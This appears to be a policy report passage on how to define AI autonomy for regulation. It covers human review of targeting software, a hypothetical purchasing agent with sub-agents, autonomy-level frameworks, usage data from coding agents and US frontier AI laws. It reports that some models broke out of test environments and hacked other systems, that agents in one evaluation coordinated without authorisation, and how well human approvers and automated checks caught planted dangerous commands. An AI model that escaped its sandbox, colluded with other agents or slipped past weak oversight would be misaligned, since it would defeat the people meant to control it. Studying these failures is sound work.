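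Accidents show that both kinds of failure happen in combat. In 2003, errors in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to two incidents that killed three people, and crews were used to relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Accidents can't show which failure is more common, because nobody investigates the thousands of decisions that went well.

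The child-protection studies provide the strongest evidence for human review, but it is perhaps the hardest to apply to targeting. Social workers had sources the software didn't control and colleagues to argue with, and their decisions started investigations, whereas a targeting decision can kill someone. A targeting team with its own analysts and time to send another drone might do equally well, but nothing in these studies suggests that an officer working alone from a list would.

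Most of these experiments also don't test what happens when software hides options from the reviewer. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between a commander who picks the wrong target among several visible ones and a commander whose software has already removed the alternatives. In the aircraft tests, every participant saw every aircraft. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Allegheny's staff could correct such errors because the software scored calls without hiding any.

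Careful approval of each target may not limit the total either, because an officer who reviews one target at a time isn't deciding whether the army should attack so many. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Officers who rejected half of the software's list would still approve about 9,000. The law doesn't require armies to attack lawful targets, and Shereshevsky fears that software will erode the restraint that used to come from limited capacity.

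Armed forces could settle much of this with their own records. For each recommendation, they would need to know what the software proposed, what else the approver could see, how long the approver took and what they decided. They would also need people who don't know the approver's decision to judge independently whether the target was valid. The important comparison is between the rejection rates for valid and invalid targets, broken down by workload and by how well the software was performing at the time.

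Exercises could supply cases with known answers. Trainers could mix false targets into an ordinary day's target list, give real targeting staff their usual workload, and count how many of the false targets they caught. Hiding the software's recommendation from a random group would show how much it had influenced the rest. To test for omissions, trainers could leave some genuine threats off the list and see whether anyone looked for them. Staff who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual, so these results would probably be a best case.

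The fault in Allegheny suggests a way to study real operations without planting faults. When an army discovers that a database entry was out of date, it can find every recommendation that relied on the entry and count how many the approvers stopped.

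## How the definitions classify AI agents that use tools

Companies that sell AI agents hold the kind of records an army would need to study its approvers, and some have published figures from them on how long agents run and how often people approve the agents' actions. But these figures don't establish whether an agent is autonomous under an activation-based definition, because an agent may have several moments that could count as its activation.

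### One task, six possible starting points

A hypothetical bicycle maker uses an agent to buy parts. In January an administrator connects the agent to the company's stock records, email and payment system, and lets it place orders of up to $2,000 without approval. On a Monday in June, the purchasing manager tells it to keep the factory supplied with brake parts over the summer as cheaply as possible. The agent writes a plan and starts three sub-agents, which forecast demand, collect quotes and check suppliers. On Tuesday it orders $1,400 worth of cable by itself. On Wednesday it asks the manager to approve an $18,000 order for callipers, and the manager clicks "approve".

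The agent has also scheduled a stock check for two o'clock every morning. The following week, during one of these checks, it finds that brake pads are running low and orders $1,900 worth while everyone is asleep. It then messages the AI purchasing agent at a chain of repair shops to recommend the supplier. That agent places a $5,000 order, and nobody at either firm reads the message.

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes features of current products that already let agents work continuously from a schedule, an issue tracker or another queue, so that people step in only when something fails.

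| Event | Why it could count as activation | Who would be the operator |
|---|---|---|
| January: payment access | Before this, the agent could only propose orders. | The administrator |
| Monday: the goal | Before this, the agent had no task. | The manager |
| Monday: the sub-agents start | Each sub-agent begins its work here. | The main agent, or nobody if an operator must be a person |
| Wednesday: the approval | The calliper order could not go ahead without it. | The manager, for that order only |
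| Next week: the 2 a.m. check | The agent was idle until the schedule restarted it. | Nobody, because the agent wrote the schedule |
| Same night: the recommendation | It sets off the repair chain's order. | Whoever set up the repair chain's agent |

The choice affects how an activation-based definition classifies the overnight order for brake pads. If activation happened in January, the manager intervened afterwards by setting the goal, so the company could argue that the agent didn't act autonomously. If activation was the 2 a.m. check, nobody intervened between it and the order, so the agent acted autonomously. An earlier starting point therefore helps a company avoid the label, because more human actions come after it.

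A regulator could count an intervention only if it concerns the particular order. The manager's goal didn't specify the pads, the quantity or the supplier, so the overnight order would be autonomous whichever event was the activation. This rule is close to the test in the Geneva text on weapons, but it classifies orders rather than agents. Under it, the cable and the brake pads were autonomous purchases and the callipers weren't, although the same software placed all three orders.

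Who the operator is matters if something goes wrong, such as the brake pads turning out to be counterfeit. If activation happened in January, the operator is an administrator who has never heard of the supplier. If it happened on Monday, the operator is a manager who was asleep when the agent placed the order. If it happened at 2 a.m., there is no operator.

Sub-agents make it harder to work out afterwards whether a person requested an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. An investigator who read only the records of a sub-agent that collects quotes might conclude that a person had asked for every quote.

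The other definitions can be applied without identifying a starting point. The agent can buy parts without human intervention, so a capability-based definition covers it from January onwards, including on days when it only makes suggestions. Someone applying a definition that covers the whole chain would also examine Wednesday's approval, because the quote collector had chosen which suppliers to contact and the manager saw only those suppliers' prices.

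The bicycle maker's agent provided decision support when it recommended a purchase to the repair chain, because the repair chain made the purchase. An influence-based definition is the most likely to cover this recommendation. Influence is also easier to prove here than it was for the bank's credit scores. If the repair chain saved its agent's inputs and still had the same model, it could rerun the agent without the recommendation and see what the agent ordered. It would have to do this many times because the model's output can vary from run to run.

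### Five roles for the user

A scale might suit agents better than a yes-or-no test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

At level 1 the user is an "operator", in a narrower sense than the Pentagon's. The purchasing manager plans the work and calls on the agent for help, for instance to compare two quotes. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over any part of it, such as negotiating the price of the callipers. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks whether price or delivery time matters more, and the manager can redirect it only by sending comments. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about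 to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The purchasing agent is at level 4 because it contacts the manager only about large orders. It would stay at level 4 whether it sent the manager 60 of its 120 monthly orders or only six, and even if the manager approved them all without reading them. Feng and colleagues do list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at this level.

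Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unsupervised on an easy task, so regulators can't infer an agent's level from its benchmark scores. Feng and colleagues also criticise AI companies' safety frameworks that treat the ability to finish certain tasks without human help as a sign of danger. Such a framework might rate an agent that earns money by itself as riskier than one that needs a single approval to do the same. Like the click test, this kind of capability test can give too much weight to one approval.

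To find an agent's level, they propose that a tester first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a required success rate, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate when either changed. Connecting the purchasing agent to the payment system would have required a renewal. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, has adopted the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

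The definition of "user" is a problem for chains of agents because it covers any human *or AI* that makes the initial request, which makes the main agent the user of its own sub-agents. If the quote collector sent an email only when the main agent told it to, it would be at level 1, the lowest on the scale, even if no person saw any of the emails. Every sub-agent in a company could be at a low level even if no people took part in the work.

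Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help developers of multi-agent systems choose agents that work well together, and warn that a system made entirely of level 5 agents could be hard to steer and audit. But each certificate would describe only one agent, and anyone reading it would also need to know whether that agent's user was a person.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further by reserving its top level for agents that can delegate some of their authority to subordinates. The purchasing agent would be at that level because of its sub-agents. A level near the bottom of the scale covers agents that can analyse and recommend but can't themselves cause a consequential effect. If the bicycle maker had a separate agent that only sent tips to other firms, that agent would belong there, even if a tip led straight to a $5,000 order.

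### Four separate scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) think one scale isn't enough, so in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* they grade agents from 0 to 5 on each of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is how far the agent can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal to many competing subgoals and, at the top, goals the agent generates for itself. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

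The examples show why the scales need to be separate. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, the same as the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. But AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy, while Claude gets 3, because AlphaGo can affect only the game. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat the two systems alike. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality, because it only drives.

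The purchasing agent would probably get 4 for autonomy, because it handles small orders alone and refers large ones to the manager. It might get 2 for generality and 4 for goal complexity, since it has to balance price, stock and reliability. Its efficacy is harder to grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones in which the agent affects the world only through people. A bank payment has real effects but doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the agent makes it without a human intermediary and without moving any object. Claude's efficacy grade of 3 reflects a similar mixture, so 3 seems about right for the purchasing agent too.

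This scheme is unusually good at recognising decision support because it has a mediated category. A system with comprehensive impact that works entirely through people gets 4 for efficacy, the same as a system with intermediate impact in the physical world. The tax office's classifier could get a high grade if the official followed nearly all its flags, even though it can't freeze a refund itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these grades as initial guidance and expect the weightings to change. The mediated category also covers only human intermediaries, so it doesn't fit a recommendation that goes to another firm's agent.

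An agent's profile can change with its tools, memory or deployment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when an agent becomes a different one. Suppose the supplier of the purchasing agent replaces the underlying model in July. The manager's goal and the administrator's permissions are still in place, but neither person has activated the new model in any ordinary sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, which would catch the change but wouldn't determine who had authorised it.

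Like the user roles, these profiles leave out much of the chain. The forecaster can't spend money and the quote collector only sends emails, so both would get low grades for efficacy. But if the forecaster overestimates demand by 20%, the main agent buys too much, and none of the three profiles shows this connection. An assessor could grade the main agent and its sub-agents as one system, but would then have to decide whether the repair chain's agent belonged to it too. Israel raised much the same objection in Geneva about counting external components as part of a weapon. The independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. Rating each agent alone could easily miss this conduct because it arose between agents.

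### How people use agents

The most detailed public measurements come from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, some with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and others with agents that customers had built on its models. The study timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

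Turn lengths rose smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new release if better models alone had caused this growth. Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed, and that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. This supports the view that autonomy is partly a choice and that anyone who tested only capability would misjudge how people use agents.

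OpenAI's staff use agents much more intensively. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's agent Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. On 11 June, the median employee who used it had agents working for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day by running several at once. That is equivalent to three agents working around the clock, or seven throughout a ten-hour day, and a person can't watch each of seven agents as closely as a single one. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of the staff who used Codex had at least five agents running simultaneously at some point, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI isn't a typical employer.

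Tasks are also getting longer. By May 2026, 25.6% of individual Codex users had asked for at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those hours from the transcripts, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating the estimates as "directional rather than exact".

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, and new users in 5%. With experience, people moved from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). Under an activation-based definition, only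 the experienced user's agent is autonomous, although that user may be paying more attention.

That reading may be too generous, because users can interrupt after the damage is done. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. In software, people can usually test or undo an agent's work, but the bicycle maker might not be able to cancel the order for callipers.

Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls by customers' own agents appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is probably too high. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

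Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The rejection rate was thus 13 times as high for plans as for individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate could reflect good judgement. To find out, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check that uses a model to review the agent's actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

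The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that people tire of confirming everything but wants more independent confirmation of the automated check's security, and notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, and the percentages don't show how often each kind of session was flagged.

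Even so, the experiment is a problem for any rule that treats a human click as the main safeguard. Such a rule would have exempted the human-approval arrangement, which let through 86% of the planted commands, and covered the automated one, which let through 11%. Anthropic began making the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. OpenAI offers a similar check for Codex and reports that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. In a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, the Codex check approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it.

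People who use agents seem to put their judgement into the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average. In a typical session, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, so a longer run without intervention may mean that the person gave better instructions. Leaving the "how" to the agent suits code because the user can check whether the result works. When an agent buys brake pads, "how" includes the choice of supplier, which may be the most important decision.

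These studies leave out much of the use for which activation is hardest to identify. Anthropic's figures on turns and approvals come from interactive sessions, in which a person has typed a request. Johnston and colleagues excluded automated batches from their running times. Anthropic's study of expertise omits non-interactive use, which the company acknowledges is a substantial share of activity. The company also can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it can't follow the agent from beginning to end. A purchase triggered by a schedule would probably not appear in any of the running times.

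Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a small study, examined 230 code changes that agents had written and that projects had accepted in May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no recorded human reviewer, though somebody may have watched the agent write the code.

### Fixing a starting point

A defender of activation can answer that the law often picks one starting point where ordinary language allows several. A bank customer who sets up a standing order in January has authorised the payment that leaves the account in June, even though nobody does anything that day. A regulator could similarly define an agent's activation as the moment when a named person gives it the power to spend money. The administrator's decision in January would then be the only one of the six events in the table that legally counts as activation. The regulator would still need the rule that an intervention must concern the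 particular order, because otherwise the company could cite Monday's goal as a later intervention.

A standing order specifies who gets the money and usually how much, whereas the purchasing agent chooses both, so its permission would need more limits. With only a limit of $2,000 an order, the agent could spend $1,900 every night for 30 nights, a total of $57,000, without asking anyone. That is more than three times the price of the callipers, which needed approval. A monthly budget would prevent this. If the permission also expired at the end of the summer, somebody would have to decide whether to activate the agent again.

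Permissions can also extend to sub-agents. Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, an agent acts alone only within a "bounded authority envelope", and what it delegates is also bounded. The bicycle maker could let the quote collector send emails but not pay anyone. Starting the sub-agent would then use the administrator's permission and would not need to count as a new activation.

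Logs can connect an action to the permission behind it. OpenAI's logs for Codex record users' prompts, approval decisions and network activity, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*. With similar records, an investigator could trace the brake pads back through the 2 a.m. check, the schedule and Monday's goal to January's permission. Each entry would have to show whether a person or an agent gave the instruction, because otherwise the main agent's instructions to its sub-agents would look like the manager's. The company that deploys an agent is often better placed to keep this record than the model's developer, who may see only disconnected requests.

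A rule could hold the deploying company responsible no matter which employee counted as the operator, and could also require it to name the person who chose the agent's permissions. This is practical where administrators control the settings for a whole organisation, as they can with Claude Code. But in many cases nobody has chosen the permissions. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on the affected plans use the automated check unless the user or an administrator has set something else, so the agent's permission to proceed without asking may come from the vendor's default. A regulator could require an explicit choice before an agent gets access to anything as consequential as a payment system.

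The repair chain's order would have its own activation and its own deployer. The chain let its agent act on messages from outside, so it would be responsible for buying the counterfeit pads. Assigning responsibility this way works less well when the harm comes from the interaction between agents. If each agent treated the other's orders as a sign of a coming shortage, both firms could end up with a year's supply of brake pads. Every order would be within its limits, and each firm could blame the other's agent.

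Even when an agent has a definite starting point, the person responsible may not be able to foresee what follows. The administrator knew in January that the agent could spend money, but not that it would use an unknown supplier in June. A partial remedy, based on the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, is to let a permission lapse whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. But frequent updates would then mean frequent renewal requests, and people who approve 97% of an agent's requests might approve those just as readily. They reject 39% of plans, so they would be more likely to read a renewal request that presented the agent's plan, with its suppliers and total budget.

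## Choosing a definition for the regulation of frontier agents

Budgets and expiring permissions would mostly bind the companies that deploy agents, while laws on frontier AI, the most capable class of models, bind the companies that train the models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws include language about autonomy in their definitions of models and harms, but they don't classify agents by whether they are autonomous.

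### The wording of the laws

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes the same phrase from SB 53, and the EU AI Act covers systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". These phrases exclude very little, because a program that only makes suggestions still has a level of autonomy, even if it is low.

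The EU law also uses autonomy for a narrower purpose, to help the European Commission decide whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, along with training compute and the number of users. But the customer often determines which tools those are. The supplier of the bicycle maker's model may not know that an administrator has connected it to a payment system.

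The words with the most legal effect in the American laws are in the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
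- evading the control of its developer or user
- engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the clause about oversight in its text of the law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains how an amendment replaced New York's original term, "critical harm", with California's definition. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly used the same words in SB 315, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the enacted definition as consistent with the other two.

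This definition determines what developers have to look for, not which companies the laws cover. The laws cover developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same two thresholds for Illinois. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they can leave out risks that fall outside the definition. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

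The clause is narrower than it looks because it covers conduct only if meaningful oversight, intervention and supervision are all absent. A developer can therefore take conduct outside the clause by pointing to any one of them. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly referred only to a model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention". Under that wording, conduct would still qualify if a supervisor watched but never intervened. New York's act doesn't define "meaningful", but a court could borrow the minimum for human involvement in California's rules on automated decisions.

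### The bills in Congress

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops "supervision" and refers to conduct with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". Its 22 definitions include neither "agent" nor "autonomy". The bill's larger differences from the state laws are that it adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model must not help with, and counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. In New York, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

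Rep. Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If such a break-in injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, New York's act probably wouldn't require a report unless the model had also deceived its developer. The July bill would require one if the break-in involved a loss of control.

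Jacobs is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. The discussion draft, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The regulator would then have to define "meaningful", and could revise the definition as evidence about reviewers accumulated. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

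### A technician who approves everything

Suppose a security company uses an agent, built on a frontier model, to find and repair weaknesses in its clients' networks. A technician must approve every command, and approves 500 in an eight-hour shift, about one a minute. The agent mistakes a power company's computers for a client's and breaks into them, and the failure that follows causes $2 billion in property damage.

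| Law or bill | Relevant words | Do the technician's clicks matter? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Yes. The clause applies only if the clicks weren't meaningful. |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" | Yes, unless the agent's help counts as assistance with a cyber weapon. |
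| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" | Perhaps for the duty of oversight, but probably not for liability. |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Probably not, because the approval concerns the model. |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Level of autonomy and access to tools | No, because the assessment concerns the model. |

The state laws could still cover this chain, since the word "meaningful" lets a court disregard approvals clicked by somebody who wasn't reading. But the developer first decides what belongs in its framework, and it could say that customers' technicians approve every command. The experiment on Claude Code suggests that such approval may be a weak safeguard, because most testers approved the dangerous command. New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible, and the technician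 would be the obvious person to blame.

The state laws don't have this problem for weapons of mass destruction. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon meets the definition even if people make every decision and do all the physical work. The same paragraph therefore treats decision support as dangerous in one clause and lets human oversight excuse it in another. The FRONTIER Act narrows that gap for cyber weapons, but if a model helped an inattentive clerk approve a huge theft, it would still be unclear how much the clerk's approval should count as human oversight.

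Military target-generation systems are mostly outside this legislation. New York's definition of catastrophic risk and the July bill both exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

### Five criteria

A definition for regulating agents should meet five criteria. It should cover chains that cause serious harm, including those with a nominal approver, and exclude ordinary software. A regulator should be able to apply it from records, and companies shouldn't be able to escape it by splitting a system in two or adding an approval click. It should also identify who is responsible.

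These criteria conflict. An approval button is easy to check for but also easy to add, while influence is harder to fake but harder to establish from ordinary records.

| Option | Covers harmful chains | Spares ordinary software | Works from records | Hard to escape | Identifies who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Not if somebody clicks | Only with a list of serious actions | Yes | No | Yes, if the law fixes the moment of activation |
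| Capability | Only if the system itself can act | Only with a list of serious actions | Partly, because some capabilities need tests | By adding a click, yes; by splitting, no | Not by itself |
| Influence | Yes | Only if limited to serious decisions | Poorly | Mostly | Not by itself |
| Graded levels | Partly | Yes, if low levels carry few duties | Partly | Partly | Not by itself |
| No definition of autonomy | Yes, if they involve a regulated model | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | The developer, but not the deployer |

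An activation-based definition of autonomy covers a lot of ordinary software unless it also limits the kinds of action that count. This is easy to miss in the debate about weapons, because the Pentagon's definition covers only systems that engage targets, which excludes nearly every program. Without that limit, the definition would include thermostats, nightly backups and spam filters, which all select and act without human intervention once somebody has switched them on. A law on agents would therefore need a list of actions serious enough to regulate.

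A capability-based definition needs the same list. Adding an approval click wouldn't help a company escape the definition if the company could remove the click. Splitting the system might, because one firm could sell a program that recommends actions but can't take them, while another firm's simple program carries out whatever it receives without selecting anything.

Defining autonomy by influence covers programs that recommend decisions, as the SCHUFA judgment did for credit scores. But influence is hard to measure. New York City's Local Law 144 left the measurement to employers, and few of them posted an audit.

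Graded levels suit a law with graded duties, and they keep a small change in an agent from moving it from permitted to forbidden. But the five user roles were designed for one agent at a time, so a company could avoid a high level by splitting the work among sub-agents that each have a low one. A regulator could grade the whole deployment instead, but it would then have to defend each boundary against companies whose agents were just above it.

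### Doing without a definition

Legislators could leave out autonomy and base duties on a model's capabilities, its developer's size or the harm it causes. Existing laws already largely do this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Deleting the clause about human oversight would remove autonomy from the law entirely, and the public would probably lose little, because a $2 billion cyberattack by a frontier model is a catastrophe regardless of who approved it.

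Size is also easier to establish than autonomy, because training compute and revenue are in a company's own records. New York counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and the revenue of affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the thresholds by dividing up its training or its business. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes simple software such as spreadsheets. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin defends the FRONTIER Act by arguing that not every developer needs the same regulation.

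Autonomy often depends on settings that the customer controls, so a developer has to prepare for unattended use even if most customers never try it. The bill described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) follows this logic. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, which is useful whether or not anyone was approving the system's actions.

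The best argument for this option is that a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to choose whichever safeguard works. In the Claude Code experiment, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did. If the law regulates systems more strictly when no human approves their actions, it gives companies a reason to choose the worse safeguard. The SAFE AI Act's liability provision would give developers a reason to choose the more effective one. Another bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

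Any definition may also become outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whose comments appear in Capitol Releases, thinks that writing "the perfect rules" and freezing them won't work. He prefers a market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

These arguments are convincing when applied to developers, but less so for the bicycle maker, the tax office and the security company, none of which has trained a frontier model. Each chose an agent's permissions or a reviewer's workload, and a law that regulates only developers would impose no duties on them. Liability could cover them too, but people have to know that software was involved before they can sue, and someone whose job application was never read may not know that.

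The thresholds also have gaps. Suppose a flaw in one model lets agents steal $10,000 from each of 110,000 companies. The total is $1.1 billion, but New York's act has no rule for whether that counts as one incident or 110,000. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, regulators could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet they would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute and would normally be a reason to lower the threshold.

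A threshold based on capability would avoid that problem but needs reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and finds that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Current law is also weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The July FRONTIER bill would require large developers to commission independent audits every year.

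### A draft rule in two parts

This report proposes a rule for deployers that would sit beside duties on developers. The developers' duties would need no definition of autonomy. The wording is the report's own and comes from no existing law or bill:

Under the first part of the definition, a company that deploys an AI system owes the strict duties if the system, once given access to its tools, takes consequential actions that no person has decided on individually, or if a change of settings alone would let it do so. Under the second part, a company that uses an AI system owes the recording duties if the system's output materially influences a high-stakes decision, whoever makes that decision.

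Part 1 combines activation (its first sentence) with capability (its second), and Part 2 uses influence. An "AI system" here is software in which a trained model, rather than a human-written rule, chooses the action or produces the output. Everything that works under one grant of permission, including sub-agents, counts as one system.

Consequential actions would include breaking into or altering other people's computer systems, operating dangerous machinery, carrying out a high-stakes decision, and spending more than a set amount, perhaps $10,000 a month. High-stakes decisions are those about a person's life, liberty, safety, health care, job, home, or credit.

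The strict duties would require a company to name the person who granted the permission and to limit its total cost and duration. The company would also have to log each action and the permission that allowed it, report serious failures, and be able to stop the system. The lighter recording duties would require the company to log each recommendation, what the decision-maker could see, how long they took and what they decided. It would report reversal rates once a year, along with the number of cases that no human saw. For material influence, the rule could borrow Colorado's proposed presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

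An approval step would take a system out of Part 1 only if nobody could remove the step without a named manager's signature and the reviewers passed a regular test with planted errors. In the tax office, for example, each official would review 50 flags known to be wrong and 50 known to be right. On average, the careful official would reject 15 of the wrong flags and one of the right ones. The official who rejects 16% at random would reject eight of each, and the one who approves everything would reject none.

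It isn't enough, however, for reviewers to reject wrong flags more often than right ones. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of ordinary permission requests. The paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they also refused about 3% of harmless commands, they would pass a test that required only a difference, despite letting 86% of the dangerous commands through. The regulator would need to set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and no single figure seems right for every decision. Even the child-protection staff in Allegheny County, among the better reviewers in the research, missed more than half of their software's mistaken flags.

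### The purchasing agent and the spreadsheet

From January, Part 1 would cover the bicycle maker's purchasing agent, because its small unapproved orders could add up to far more than $10,000 a month. The company would have to name the administrator, add a monthly budget and an end date, and link each order to the permission. The manager's approval of the callipers wouldn't exempt the agent, because it could still buy other parts without approval. Giving the quotes and the payments to different sub-agents wouldn't exempt it either.

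Part 1 would no longer apply to the company if it required approval for every order and locked that setting, and if the manager passed the test. The company would then have no duties under the rule, because buying brake parts isn't on the list of high-stakes decisions.

The agent's recommendation to the repair chain would not trigger Part 2 either. The chain's own agent might come under Part 1, depending on how much it could spend, and both firms' logs would then help explain a bad order. But neither firm would have a duty to prevent exchanges between the two agents from causing a shortage.

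Suppose a recruiter enters each applicant's test mark and years of experience in a spreadsheet, gives the mark double weight and sorts the list. Neither part applies because a person wrote the formula. This is the right result for most spreadsheets, but it doesn't protect the applicants at the bottom of the list, whose CVs may go unread just as they might if a neural network had ranked them. They would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

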